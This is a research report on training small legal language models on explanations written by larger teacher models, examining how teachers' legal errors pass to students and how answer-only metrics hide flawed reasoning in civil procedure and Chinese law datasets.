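# Training legal models on explanations written by another model: how the teacher's errors reach the student

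## Teacher models, student models and legal questions

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. The largest models write fluent legal analysis, but they need a lot of hardware and mostly run on the servers of the companies that sell them. A model with a few billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) fits on a single workstation, but it tends to do badly on questions that take several steps to answer.

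A common approach is to have a large model, the teacher, write worked answers and to train a small model, the student, to reproduce them. This report uses "explanation" and "rationale" interchangeably for the text the teacher writes to support an answer. For a legal question, the explanation might state a rule of procedure, apply it to the facts and end with the word "correct" or "incorrect". A computer can check that last word against an answer key, but there is no key for the sentences before it, which make up most of what the student learns to write.

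### How a student learns from an explanation

The training step is supervised fine-tuning. The developer takes a model that already handles ordinary language, gives it a question, and adjusts its parameters so that a chosen target text becomes a more probable continuation. Here the target is the teacher's explanation together with the answer. Training lowers a quantity known as the loss:

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

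Here x is the question, and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the target text. The student assigns each target token a probability based on the question and all the earlier target tokens. The loss is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, with the sign changed. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

That sum does not depend on whether the target text is true. If an explanation is 80 tokens long and the verdict is one token, 80 of the 81 terms come from the explanation, and a sentence that misstates a federal rule is counted the same way as one that states it correctly. The false sentence may even add more to the sum at first, if the student has learned enough correct law to assign it a low probability.

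### From copied answers to copied reasoning

Knowledge distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. In its usual form, the student copies the teacher's answers or its probabilities over the possible answers. By 2022, large models could write out intermediate steps when prompted (chain-of-thought prompting), and Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) used those steps as training text in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*. Their teacher was a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. On a set of arithmetic word problems, a student with 6.7 billion parameters got 33% right after training on explanations, against 15% after training on bare answers. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, it did worse with explanations, getting 57% right against 76% with bare answers. Legal questions look more like the second test than the first, so training on explanations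 may not improve a student's answers to them.

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, trained the student to produce the answer and the explanation as separate tasks. Their loss is the answer loss plus λ times the explanation loss, where λ is a weight the developer sets. A student with 770 million parameters, trained on 80% of the available data, beat a 540-billion-parameter teacher on one benchmark. Their student can answer without writing an explanation, whereas in the layout that Ho and colleagues used, the explanation comes first, so the student predicts the answer partly from its own reasoning. The Orca project, also from 2023, fine-tuned a smaller model on step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4. Chlapanis, Androutsopoulos and Galanis (2024), in *Archimedes-AUEB at SemEval-2024 Task 5*, then applied the approach to US civil procedure, with GPT-3.5 as the teacher and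 Llama-2-7B as the student.

A stronger teacher does not always help. The 2025 paper *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* compared explanations from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with those from a 3-billion-parameter one, and the smallest students did better when trained on the smaller teacher's explanations.

How much the teacher's errors matter depends partly on what the student learns from its explanations. Ho and colleagues thought that students mainly learn the structure of the reasoning rather than the teacher's particular output. That is plausible for arithmetic, where a small model mostly needs to learn to work in steps. It is less plausible for law, where a step often requires specific knowledge, such as which court's rules apply or when a deadline runs out, and a well-structured argument can be wrong because it relies on the wrong rule.

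### Why lawyers want a small model of their own

The strongest reason is confidentiality. *Can Small-Firm Lawyers Use AI Without Compromising Client Confidentiality?* (Diab, 2026) describes lawyers at small firms who find ChatGPT and Claude useful and fairly cheap, but are unsure whether they can upload client documents without breaching their duties to clients. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) states that many firms cannot send client material to outside services, which rules out hosted models for much of their work.

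Running a model in the office does not remove every confidentiality risk. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, reprinted in part in The Bar Examiner, calls for a client's informed consent before a lawyer enters that client's information into many "self-learning" tools, which continue to learn from what users type. Even if only one firm's lawyers use the tool, one client's information could surface in work for another. Training a student on the firm's client files would seem to raise the same problem. A firm can avoid it by following Demir's suggestion to collect the teacher's output on public material, such as published court opinions, and to use client documents only with the finished student.

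Cost is a weaker reason to use a small model than it used to be. Demir paid about 7 to 66 cents per thousand short legal questions for the hosted language models in the study. Vaddi (2026), in *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?*, notes that the bill grows with the number of queries and that delay matters too. A small model may still save money on bulk work with long documents. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) reports that Olava Extract, a self-hosted small model, gave the best overall results at extracting terms from contracts, at a fraction of the running cost of the large general models. However, finding a term in a contract is a different task from arguing about its effect.

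It is unclear whether small models are good enough at legal tasks without further training. Vaddi tested nine models on three legal benchmarks using prompts alone. One that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token averaged 46.5%, close to the 47.2% of GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model. A 9-billion-parameter model came last with 17.7%, so size alone is a poor guide to performance. However, GPT-4o-mini is now a weak standard for comparison. It came last of the ten models Demir tested on CaseHOLD, a set of questions about what a cited case decided, scoring 67.4% against 88.2% for the best.

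Demir also trained a student model. Its teacher was Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option and writes no text, so the student had far less to copy than it would from explanations. In this version of CaseHOLD, the right option was sometimes "none of these". After about 90 minutes of training on one graphics card, the student, Qwen3-8B, scored 63.8%, compared with Jev's 63.9%. Like Jev, it chose "none of these" too often, doing so on 24.6% of the questions that did have a right holding (Jev: 26.2%). The same small model reached 74.9% when Demir trained it on the true answers instead, which suggests that learning from Jev had held it back.

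### The parts of a legal question

One question from a US textbook on civil procedure, the law of how courts handle lawsuits, has the usual parts. Yasuda, from Oregon, sues Boyle, from Idaho, in an Oregon state court for $250,000 over unfair competition. Ten days later, before an answer is due, Boyle moves the case to federal court, a step called removal. Five days after that, Boyle files an answer that includes an objection to personal jurisdiction, the court's power over this particular defendant. The question is what happens to the objection.

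The book offers five candidate answers. According to both C and D, removal did not waive the objection. C adds that the federal court will reject the objection because federal courts have broader personal jurisdiction than state courts. According to D, the court should dismiss the case if Boyle is not subject to jurisdiction in Oregon. D is right because, under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 4(k)(1)(A), the federal court in a case like this has the same reach over a defendant as the courts of the state where it sits. C is right only about waiver. The analysis is the passage that applies the rule to the facts to reach a verdict on each candidate.

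Law schools teach students to write such an analysis in a fixed order called IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion). For Boyle, the issue is whether the objection survives removal and by what standard the federal court judges it. The rules are Rule 4(k)(1)(A) and the principle that removal changes the court but not the defences. In the application, the student explains that Boyle removed the case before an answer was due and then raised the objection in the answer, and so did not waive it. The conclusion is D.

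A model can recite a legal rule word for word and still misapply it. In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) give the example of Marla, who leaves Montana for a two-year course in Denver and has no settled plan for afterwards. A person's domicile, the home that counts for jurisdiction, is where she lives with the intent to remain indefinitely. Many models conclude from the length of the course that Marla's domicile is still Montana. But "indefinitely" in this rule means without a definite plan to leave, so her domicile is Colorado.

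### The civil procedure dataset

Both examples come from *The Glannon Guide to Civil Procedure*, by Joseph Glannon of Suffolk University, a study guide that teaches through multiple-choice questions. Bongard, Held and Habernal (2022), in *The Legal Argument Reasoning Task in Civil Procedure*, turned it into a dataset with the permission of author and publisher. The book has 25 chapters, and each question has three to five candidate answers, of which one is correct. Bongard and colleagues made every candidate into a separate yes/no item, 918 in all. An item holds:

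- an introduction, in which Glannon teaches the topic and usually gives the rule;
- the question, with the facts;
- one candidate answer;
- a label, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect;
- Glannon's analysis, both the part about this candidate and the whole passage.

A program could extract most of this, but the researchers had to split the analyses by hand, and some of the resulting parts contain little reasoning. The part for candidate D in Boyle's case has three short sentences, which state that D is correct, that Boyle has not waived the objection and that a court without jurisdiction should dismiss. The reasons why removal waives nothing are in Glannon's remarks on A and B. Training explanations built from the separate parts will therefore also be uneven.

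Glannon tends to put the harder questions at the end of a chapter, so the researchers used the first 80% of each chapter for training, the next 10% for development (trying out and adjusting a system) and the last 10% for the final test.

The dataset became Task 5 of SemEval-2024, a competition for language-processing systems. The competition version has 848 items: 666 for training, 84 for development and 98 for the test. Entries had to work from the introduction, question and candidate answer alone, according to the organisers' page, TrustHLT's *SemEval 2024 Task 5*. Competitors had Glannon's analyses for the training and development items but not for the test items. Bongard and colleagues had left the analyses out of their own experiments but suggested trying them as a way to improve a model's reasoning, which Chlapanis and colleagues did.

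Mishra and colleagues used the same book in its original multiple-choice format. Each of the 175 questions includes the legal context, all the options and the expert's answer. The context supplies the necessary rules, so the questions mainly test whether a model can apply them.

In the yes/no form, a model sees one candidate answer at a time and can contradict itself. Bongard and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model, Legal-BERT, marked all four candidates correct on a question about a late-added claim, although the four were incompatible. The multiple-choice form requires a single answer. Both forms are small, and on the 98 test items one answer changes accuracy by about one percentage point.

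### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is the share of items a model gets right. It works well enough for the 175 multiple-choice questions, since random guessing gets only about one in four right. But it is misleading for the yes/no items, because most candidate answers are wrong. Only 17 of the 84 development items are labelled "correct", so a program that always answers "incorrect" gets 67 of them right, or 79.8%.

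F1 exposes such a program. For the label "correct", precision is the share of the answers a model marked correct that really are correct. Recall is the share of the really correct answers that the model marked as such. F1 combines the two: twice their product, divided by their sum. It is high only when both are high. One can compute an F1 for the label "incorrect" in the same way and average the two, which gives the macro F1 that Bongard and colleagues report. Compare the lazy program with an imaginary model that marks 20 of the 84 candidates correct and is right about 10 of them:

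| | Accuracy | F1 for "correct" | F1 for "incorrect" | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "incorrect" | 79.8% | 0 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Marks 20 correct, 10 rightly | 79.8% | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

Both models have the same accuracy, but only the second identified any correct answers, which is why the competition ranked entries by F1. The bottom entry on TrustHLT's leaderboard had an F1 of 0.427, although its accuracy of 74.5% was higher than that of most entries above it. A model that labelled all 98 test candidates "incorrect" would get exactly these scores if 25 of the candidates were correct.

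F1 corrects only for the imbalance. Like accuracy, it compares a model's label with the book's label and does not use Glannon's analysis. A model that marks candidate D correct gets the same credit whether its reasoning follows the rules on removal or rests on the false premise that objections to personal jurisdiction can't be waived.

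## How explanations for training are produced

Most legal datasets contain questions and answers with little or no reasoning, so a developer who wants to train on explanations usually needs a teacher model to write them. The explanations depend heavily on the prompt, which may contain the question alone, the question and the correct answer, or the question, the answer and an expert's analysis. A developer can also ask the teacher to write a new question along with its answer and explanation. Some projects combine these methods.

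### The question alone

The simplest method is to give the teacher a question and keep the reasoning it writes while working out its own answer. Since 2025 the teacher has often been DeepSeek-R1, which writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *Context Reasoner* (2025) used it on cases under the EU's data protection law, the EU AI Act and the US health-privacy law, and kept the reasoning and solution if a verifier approved them. *OpenThoughts* (2025) used it on 2,000 examples from the US Supreme Court, where the task was to label an opinion as conservative, liberal or neither. DeepSeek-R1 answered each one five times, and the developers kept the majority answer. They did not use the experts' own labels in the training data.

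The recipe also works for tasks that have no answer key. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) gave the teacher a court opinion to summarize, then trained different students to predict only the summary, only the reasoning that came before it, or both.

Errors in the explanations come from the teacher. A teacher that has not learned the relevant legal rule often writes a wrong one in fluent prose. Taking a vote over five attempts removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but not those the teacher makes every time.

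Wrong citations are hard to repair afterwards. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (2025) tested one repair method on 100 real questions for which existing models could not fully and correctly name the statutes. Three models answered the questions, and a program replaced each statute they cited with the closest match in a database. Three lawyers checked the replacements and found a little over 80% of them correct on average. Even a correct replacement does not fix an argument that the teacher based on a different statute.

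### The question and the correct answer

In answer-shown generation, the teacher receives the correct answer before writing an explanation. Every question yields a training example, and its final answer is always correct. The drawback is that the teacher does not have to work out the answer. It only has to produce reasons that support it, which in law is possible for almost any conclusion.

In *Unilaw-R1*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used this method for the questions their teacher got wrong. They were training a 7-billion-parameter student for Chinese law and had 26,365 multiple-choice questions from a public dataset, plus 1,700 from China's national judicial examination. They reserved 800 of the exam questions for testing. None of the questions came with an explanation.

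DeepSeek-R1 answered each question without seeing the correct answer, and a program then compared the two. If they matched exactly, the researchers kept the reasoning. If not, they discarded the response and sent the question and its correct answer to DeepSeek-V3, a general model from the same company. They instructed V3 to analyze every option, with legal provisions where appropriate, and to treat the correct answer as a reference, not simply derive its answer from it.

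The output does not show whether DeepSeek-V3 followed that last instruction, because the text argues for the correct option either way. The questions that the teacher could not solve thus receive explanations written to support a known answer. These are presumably the hardest questions in the collection, and DeepSeek-V3 scored lower on the 800 test questions than DeepSeek-R1, the model it replaced (50.6% against 55.2%).

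The number of such explanations that reached the student is uncertain. If DeepSeek-R1 did about as well on the 27,000 or so training questions as on the test, it failed roughly 12,000 of them. According to the paper's main text, the researchers sampled 10% of the failures for new explanations. That would be about 1,200 examples, or 7% of the finished dataset if they all passed the final check. The appendix describes the same step without mentioning sampling.

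Cai and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite a tenth of the reasoning that had passed the answer check, to vary it and bring it closer to legal convention. They instructed the model to make article numbers agree with the official texts, but did not include those texts in the prompt. They also told it that it need not evaluate whether the analysis was correct. Finally, DeepSeek-V3 judged all the reasoning, including its own, against five rules. The rule on citations required only that the reasoning state them clearly. The finished dataset has 16,535 examples, whose reasoning averages 723 tokens.

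Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, used answer-shown generation for every case. Their teacher, usually a 72-billion-parameter model, received the facts of a Chinese criminal case together with the court's judgment. In early experiments with a loosely worded prompt, the teacher produced what they called "backward, label-first explanations". They then required the teacher to follow four steps in order: extract the facts, find the statute, determine the charge, and work out the sentence. A student trained on the ordered explanations did better.

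The fixed order changes how the explanation reads, but the teacher still has the court's sentence in its prompt when it selects the facts. This is a particular problem for prison terms, because the facts rarely settle on an exact number of months. Chinese law, for example, allows up to three years for an intentional injury that the courts class as minor. Models tend to fill such gaps with made-up details. In one worked case in the paper, a man pushed his neighbour and broke the neighbour's leg. The reasoning, apparently written by a trained model, reduces the sentence because the man surrendered voluntarily, though the facts as printed mention no surrender. It arrives at 10 months, while the court gave 12. A teacher that has to arrive at exactly 12 is probably even more likely to invent a circumstance.

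Outside law, some developers try to keep the supplied answer out of the explanation. In *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025), the teacher receives the correct label and is instructed to justify it in two to five sentences without using "yes", "no", "true", "false" or a synonym. The pipeline in *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) scans the reasoning for any mention of the "original answer", to stop the teacher from cheating. Both measures catch an explanation that explicitly gives the answer away, but not one that the teacher composed to fit the answer and worded carefully.

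### The question, the answer and an expert's analysis

Chlapanis and colleagues had Glannon's own analysis of every training item, a resource most developers lack. Their teacher, GPT-3.5, is far weaker than current models, but they published their prompts and examples in unusual detail, so readers can trace the text from the book to the student.

The researchers had GPT-3.5 reword Glannon's analyses for training and called the results "human-guided explanations". They wanted short, formal explanations in which a lawyer could easily spot a fallacy. Glannon's originals are long and informal, and they refer to candidate answers by letters, which are meaningless once each candidate is a separate yes/no item.

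The prompt gives GPT-3.5 the role of an expert lawyer in US civil procedure. It contains one worked example, then the new item's introduction, question, candidate answer and analysis. It instructs the model to read the analysis carefully and explain briefly and formally why the answer is correct (or incorrect), without mentioning the letters A to D.

One item concerns Whitney, from Rhode Island, who goes skiing in Vermont and signs away the right to sue when buying a lift ticket. Whitney falls on a bare patch of rocks and sues the ski operator in a federal court in Rhode Island. This is a diversity action, in which a federal court hears a state-law claim because the parties come from different states. Vermont would enforce the waiver and Rhode Island would not, so Whitney's claim depends largely on which state's law applies. The candidate answer is Vermont's, because the accident happened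 there, and it is correct.

Reaching Vermont law takes two steps. In *Klaxon v. Stentor* (1941), the Supreme Court held that a federal court in a diversity case uses the choice-of-law rules of the state where it sits, here Rhode Island. Under Rhode Island's rule for injuries, as given in the question, the court applies the law of the place where the injury occurred, which is Vermont. Glannon's analysis of this candidate is a single sentence about the second step, since the introduction has already covered *Klaxon*, so a good rewording has to combine both steps.

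An explanation can easily leave out a step in the legal argument. For this item, the paper prints the trained student's explanation rather than the teacher's rewording. The student's explanation is that the judge would apply Vermont law because *Klaxon* requires the local state's choice-of-law rules. It omits what Rhode Island's rule provides, and without that step the argument could equally support applying Rhode Island law.

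The worked example in the prompt has a similar weakness. Arthur, whose home in Georgia caught fire because of a faulty toaster, wants to sue the manufacturer. The candidate answer is that the Southern District of Illinois is not a proper venue (a district where the case may be heard) because none of the relevant events took place there and the company does not reside there. Glannon's analysis, as the prompt gives it, only confirms the answer. The example response that GPT-3.5 is supposed to imitate gives only the reason about residence. Either the company's residence or the relevant events would be enough to make the venue proper, so the explanation has to rule out both.

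The example therefore shows GPT-3.5 how to add reasons that are not in the analysis and omit one that is. When an explanation is based on an expert's text, any part that the text doesn't cover is only as reliable as the teacher's own knowledge.

Other projects start from different expert writing. For *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a model reworded bar exam explanations into IRAC form, and the researchers scored only the option the student chose. For *LegalOne* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues split Chinese court judgments into facts, reasoning and decision, and linked each judgment to the statutes it cites. The teacher then worked through each case in stages, using retrieved statutes and written protocols from legal professionals. They warn that naive copying from a general model may spread and amplify its legal errors.

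A model then rewrote the reasoning to remove direct citations and phrases such as "according to the reference materials", because the student would not have those materials when it answered real questions. Li and colleagues expect this to reduce invented citations. It might also lead the student to invent citations, since the student learns to state from memory what the teacher had looked up. The rewriting also makes errors harder to find, because a reviewer can no longer see which source a sentence came from.

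### A new question

The civil procedure book is a small source. After Chlapanis and colleagues moved 101 training items into their development set, they had 565 left for training, so they had GPT-3.5 invent more questions modelled on the existing ones, in a two-stage procedure they call multiple-choice mutation.

In stage A, GPT-3.5 receives an item from the book and writes a multiple-choice question on the same point of law, with four options and a note of which is correct. A plain request for a question in the same style gave poor results. From the skiing item, GPT-3.5 produced a lawsuit in a federal court in Georgia, and one of the options was New York law, "where the federal court is located". The researchers therefore changed the prompt so that GPT-3.5 first names the legal concept and then invents a new set of facts. (GPT-4 did not need this help.)

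The revised prompt turned the skiing accident into a dispute over an antique clock. The new question is coherent, but the reader can no longer answer it from the text alone. Glannon gives each state's choice-of-law rule, whereas the clock question asks what "traditional" doctrine would require without explaining that doctrine.

In stage B, GPT-3.5 gets the new question and its options, but not the answer from stage A. It answers again and explains in one sentence why each option is right or wrong. If the two answers differ, which happened about 30% of the time, the researchers discard the question. Otherwise each option becomes a separate yes/no item with its own explanation, so one invented question adds four items to the training set.

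GPT-3.5 can choose the same answer twice and make the same mistake both times. In another mutation of the skiing item, Alex, from Florida, buys an artwork from Carter, from California. Their contract provides that any disputes will be resolved in Arizona, but Alex sues in a federal court in Florida. Asked which state's contract law would apply, GPT-3.5 chose Arizona both times. It explained that California is wrong because the contract "specifies the choice of law". But the clause as printed only settles where the parties will resolve their disputes, not which state's law governs the contract. Under *Klaxon*, which the original question was meant to teach, the Florida court would begin with Florida's choice-of-law rules.

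Some errors were already in the prompts, in the worked examples that GPT-3.5 received as patterns to follow. The example for stage A states that a proper venue can be the district where the defendant resides or where the relevant events occurred, but then marks a district in New York as correct because the plaintiff lives there. In the example for stage B, a customer sues a company with its headquarters in Delaware. The sample explanation rejects Delaware because nothing important to the claim happened there, although the defendant's residence would be enough.

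The rewording and mutation cost less than $20 in total, which is less than a lawyer would have charged for an hour of checking the output. The student's scores fell when the researchers added a second round of mutations from the same items, perhaps because its training data then contained too many variants of the same problem.

More recent projects generate questions directly from legal texts. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LexPro-1.0 Technical Report*, gave a model passages of Chinese law and asked it for concise question-and-answer pairs taken straight from the text, such as a question about what a certain article of the Civil Code provides, with its answer. This gives the model little room to invent content, but the pairs contain hardly any reasoning.

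In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 turn sections of German statutes into questions with a single simple prompt. From a section providing that possession passes to the heir, it might ask which section governs the inheritance of possession. They found that training on such questions can make a student model worse. They also built a second dataset with four levels of difficulty: questions about the wording, questions as a client would put them, short scenarios, and cases that need several sections at once. A reviewing model that saw only the statute cut this dataset from 31,777 questions to 23,905.

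The table shows the effect on Llama 3.1 8B, with another model grading its answers to open questions.

| Training data | Questions on legal web documents | Questions on the German Civil Code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 39.2% |
| Simple prompt | 35.4% | 37.6% |
| Four levels, with review | 55.4% | 59.2% |

The second dataset differs from the first in both the range of questions and the review, so comparing them does not show which change helped. The reviewer passed all 441 questions that combine several sections, where one would expect mistakes to be most common.

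Limiting the teacher to one section can also lead to oversimplified answers. In one example, a sole heir asks whether to wait for court proceedings before getting access to a dead brother's belongings. The example's answer is no, because legal possession passes at once. But the section does not mention court proceedings, and an heir with legal possession may still be unable to get to the belongings if someone else has the keys.

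In *Autodata*, Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) test each invented question before using it. A model reads a court opinion or another legal document and writes a question and a grading rubric, which lists the points a good answer should contain. A 4-billion-parameter model attempts the question five times and a much larger one attempts it three times. A judge model reviews the results and either accepts the question or sends it back with suggestions. At first the questions were too hard for the small model, which averaged 16% and often scored zero. After about five rounds per question, it averaged 28% on the accepted questions.

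The small model then trains by reinforcement learning. It writes its own answers, and a judge scores them against the rubric. A misstated rule can still reach the small model, even though it never copies a teacher's explanation, because if the rubric contains the misstatement, the judge will award points for repeating it.

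## Why a correct answer can rest on flawed legal reasoning

Many false arguments end in the right answer because there are only a few possible answers. A yes/no label has two values, and an option letter has four or five. The explanation before it may run to 80 tokens or several hundred, and a model could write a practically unlimited number of false arguments in that space.

### How false arguments reach the right label

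It is especially easy to reject a wrong candidate for a bad reason. Candidate C in Boyle's case is wrong because it gives the federal court broader personal jurisdiction than Oregon's courts have. But a model could reject C on the ground that removal waives the objection, that federal courts have narrower jurisdiction than state courts, or that Boyle had to object before removing the case. All three grounds are false, but each leads to the label "incorrect", which matches the key.

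A multiple-choice question is a somewhat stricter test because the model has to choose one option. It can still choose the correct one by eliminating the others for bad reasons, or by guessing.

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, express the problem as a formula. They train models by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends only on the final answer. Let α be the probability that the model's reasoning is valid, and ε the probability that flawed reasoning reaches the right answer anyway. If valid reasoning always succeeds and each right answer earns a reward of 1, the average reward is:

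α + ε(1 − α)

The second term is reward for flawed reasoning. Dividing it by the whole gives the share of right answers that rest on flawed reasoning:

ε(1 − α) / [α + ε(1 − α)]

Ye and colleagues treat ε as small, which is reasonable if the answer is an unusual number. It is not reasonable for a legal label. Suppose that half of a model's explanations are valid, so that α is 0.5. The flawed share then depends on how easy the right answer is to hit:

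| How flawed reasoning arrives at an answer | ε | Flawed share of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely hits an unusual number | 0.01 | 1% |
| Picks one of four options at random | 0.25 | 20% |
| Picks "correct" or "incorrect" at random | 0.5 | 33% |
| Always ends in "incorrect", where 80% of candidates are wrong | 0.8 | 44% |

The last row is close to the situation in the civil procedure dataset.

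Even in mathematics, correct answers often rest on flawed reasoning. Ye and colleagues had Claude judge 2,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and 26% of the responses with a right answer contained flawed reasoning. In one example, the problem is to find how many weighings it takes to identify a counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The model begins by weighing the two lightest coins against the two heaviest, which would not balance even if all four were genuine. Its deductions from that weighing are worthless, but it still reaches the right answer of two.

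### Two legal errors in published training material

Two errors in the training examples that Chlapanis and colleagues published show how this happens in law. The researchers did not report them as errors, but both are visible on a close reading.

In one invented question, Alex, from Florida, bought artwork from Carter, from California. GPT-3.5 mistook a clause about where disputes will be resolved for a choice of Arizona law. Lawyers call this a forum-selection clause, which is different from a choice-of-law clause. Many contracts contain both.

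Without a choice-of-law clause, the federal court in Florida would follow Florida's choice-of-law rules, which generally point to the law of the state where the parties made the contract. The forum-selection clause might lead the court to transfer the case to Arizona, where the court would apply Arizona's choice-of-law rules. But those rules could point to another state's contract law.

The paper prints this question with omissions, so the full version may contain a choice-of-law clause that makes the explanation true. As printed, the question produces four training items from one false premise. New York law is labelled "incorrect", which is almost certainly right, because nothing in the printed facts connects the dispute with New York. California law is also labelled "incorrect", but that label may be wrong, because the printed facts do not include where Alex and Carter made their contract.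 Whether or not that label is right, the explanation for California is bad, because it relies on a choice of law that the printed clause does not make.

The other error is in the worked example that GPT-3.5 received as a pattern for inventing questions. Sophia, from New York, wants to sue Eric, from Texas, for infringing her copyright. Eric often travels to New York for business meetings. The example gives the Southern District of New York as the proper venue, and the reason it gives is that Sophia lives there.

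Section 1391(b) of Title 28 of the US Code, the general venue statute, allows a suit in a district where any defendant resides, if all the defendants reside in the state containing that district, or in a district where a substantial part of the events took place. If no district qualifies, the plaintiff may sue in any district where any defendant is subject to personal jurisdiction. Copyright suits fall under section 1400(a) of the same title, which allows them where the defendant or the defendant's agent "resides or may be found". Courts generally take "may be found" to cover any district where the defendant is subject to personal jurisdiction. Neither section makes the plaintiff's home a ground for venue.

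The example has four options, and the false rule gives the following results:

| District | If venue lies where the plaintiff lives | Under section 1400(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Southern New York, where Sophia lives | Proper | Proper only if Eric "may be found" there |
| Western Texas, where Eric lives | Not proper | Proper |
| Eastern New York, where Eric goes to meetings | Not proper | Arguable, depending on Eric's contacts there |
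| Northern Texas, where Sophia created the work | Not proper | Probably not proper |

A model that had learned the false rule would reject Northern Texas, as it should, and would get full credit for the label. The same rule would make it reject Western Texas, the one district that is clearly proper. The example's answer key has the same error, so a program that compared the model's answers with this key would find nothing wrong with either. (The option for Northern Texas also contradicts the question, according to which Sophia has never been to Texas.)

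### Checking every premise

To find out how often right answers come with bad reasoning, someone has to check the reasoning itself. Mishra and colleagues did this for the 175 multiple-choice questions from Glannon's book. They had five models answer step by step and treated every step before the final answer as a premise. They then distinguished three kinds of error in premises:

- Misinterpretation: the model misreads or omits part of the rule, the facts or the options, applies a rule wrongly or incompletely, or makes a wrong assumption based on the text.
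- Irrelevant premise: the statement does not help to answer the question, even if it is true.
- Factual hallucination: the statement contradicts the facts in the question or has no basis in them.

A reader can catch a factual hallucination by comparing the premise with the question. To catch a misinterpretation, the reader usually also needs the expert's answer, because even when the facts are accurate, the inference from them may be wrong.

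Mishra and colleagues also classified the conclusions. A wrong conclusion may follow from false or incomplete premises. A right conclusion may also rest on false or incomplete premises, and the researchers counted both cases as errors. In another category, "right conclusion with hallucinated content", the model picks the right letter but garbles the option's text.

They used two scores. The soundness score of an explanation is the share of its premises that are free of error:

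S = number of sound premises / total number of premises

The correctness score, C, is 1 if every premise is sound and the final answer is right, and 0 otherwise. Averaged over all the questions, C is the share of explanations that are right from beginning to end. With A for accuracy, the share of right answers that come with at least one flaw is therefore:

1 − C/A

For GPT-4o, that is 1 − 0.445/0.737, or about 40%.

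Four university students graded only a sample of 120 explanations, which four of the models wrote for the same 30 questions. This took each student between half an hour and an hour. GPT-4o then graded all 875 explanations from the five models, including its own. The shares of flawed explanations in the table are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Soundness | Accuracy | Correctness | Flawed share of right answers, graded by GPT-4o | Flawed share of right answers, graded by people |
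|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.623 | 0.371 | 0.131 | 65% | 4 of 8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.493 | 0.451 | 0.137 | 70% | 5 of 13 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.607 | 0.417 | 0.217 | 48% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.738 | 0.725 | 0.417 | 42% | 3 of 18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.784 | 0.737 | 0.445 | 40% | not graded |

The human graders found far fewer flawed explanations behind right answers than GPT-4o did, especially for GPT-4-turbo. Mishra and colleagues also give a second, even lower count for the same sample, 1 of 17. Part of the gap may be chance, since the sample is small. But GPT-4o also flagged 6% to 14% of the premises that people had found sound, and a single false flag fails a whole explanation. The student graders, however, may have missed errors that a lawyer would have noticed. The 40% figure for GPT-4o is probably too high, but nobody has checked it by hand.

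Some of the flaws are very slight. In one published example, a model writes that Marla's intent is "somewhat ambiguous", describes her plans and correctly concludes that her domicile is Colorado. GPT-4o classed this as a right conclusion from false premises, on the grounds that Marla's plans were open-ended rather than ambiguous. Yet Mishra and colleagues also call her plans ambiguous when they explain the correct answer.

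### Where the errors are

Most of the individual premises passed GPT-4o's check, except in Llama-3-8B's explanations, where just under half did. GPT-4o wrote between five and six premises per question, and 78% of them passed. At least 44.5% of its explanations had no errors, compared with the roughly 25% expected if errors fell at random, so the errors must cluster in certain explanations.

Mishra and colleagues think that much of an explanation repeats the rules and facts the model has just read, and that most errors occur in the smaller part where the model has to draw its own inferences. If so, a high soundness score is weak evidence of good reasoning, because a model can copy four sentences correctly from the question and then make a mistake in the fifth, which decides the case.

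In the hand-graded sample, the students recorded 131 errors in 537 premises. Of these, 115 were misinterpretations, eight were factual hallucinations and eight were irrelevant premises. The questions supplied the legal rules, so the models had little need to recall any law. A teacher model that must recall the law has more opportunities to make errors.

The GPT-4o grades also suggest that better models' flawed explanations more often end in the right answer. About 137 of GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations failed the correctness test, and about 35 of those ended in the right answer. For GPT-4o, about 97 failed, and about 51 of those ended in the right answer. Discarding every explanation with a wrong answer would have removed about three quarters of GPT-3.5-turbo's flawed explanations but fewer than half of GPT-4o's. The human grades are much weaker evidence of the same pattern. By those grades,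 the same rule would have removed 20 of 23 flawed explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo and 12 of 15 by GPT-4-turbo.

Mishra and colleagues suspect that models often reach right answers from bad premises because they rely on superficial patterns from their training, and the book or similar questions may have been in the training data. The written reasoning may also contribute less to the answer than it appears to. The scores alone don't show whether right answers came from these causes or from elimination or luck, though elimination or luck must account for a good deal of Mistral-7B's 37%.

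Mishra and colleagues also tried putting descriptions of the errors into the prompt. Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose by 2 to 4 percentage points with each of four prompting methods. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved with two of the methods and got worse with the other two. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it is unclear whether the reasoning improved.

### Measurements on newer models

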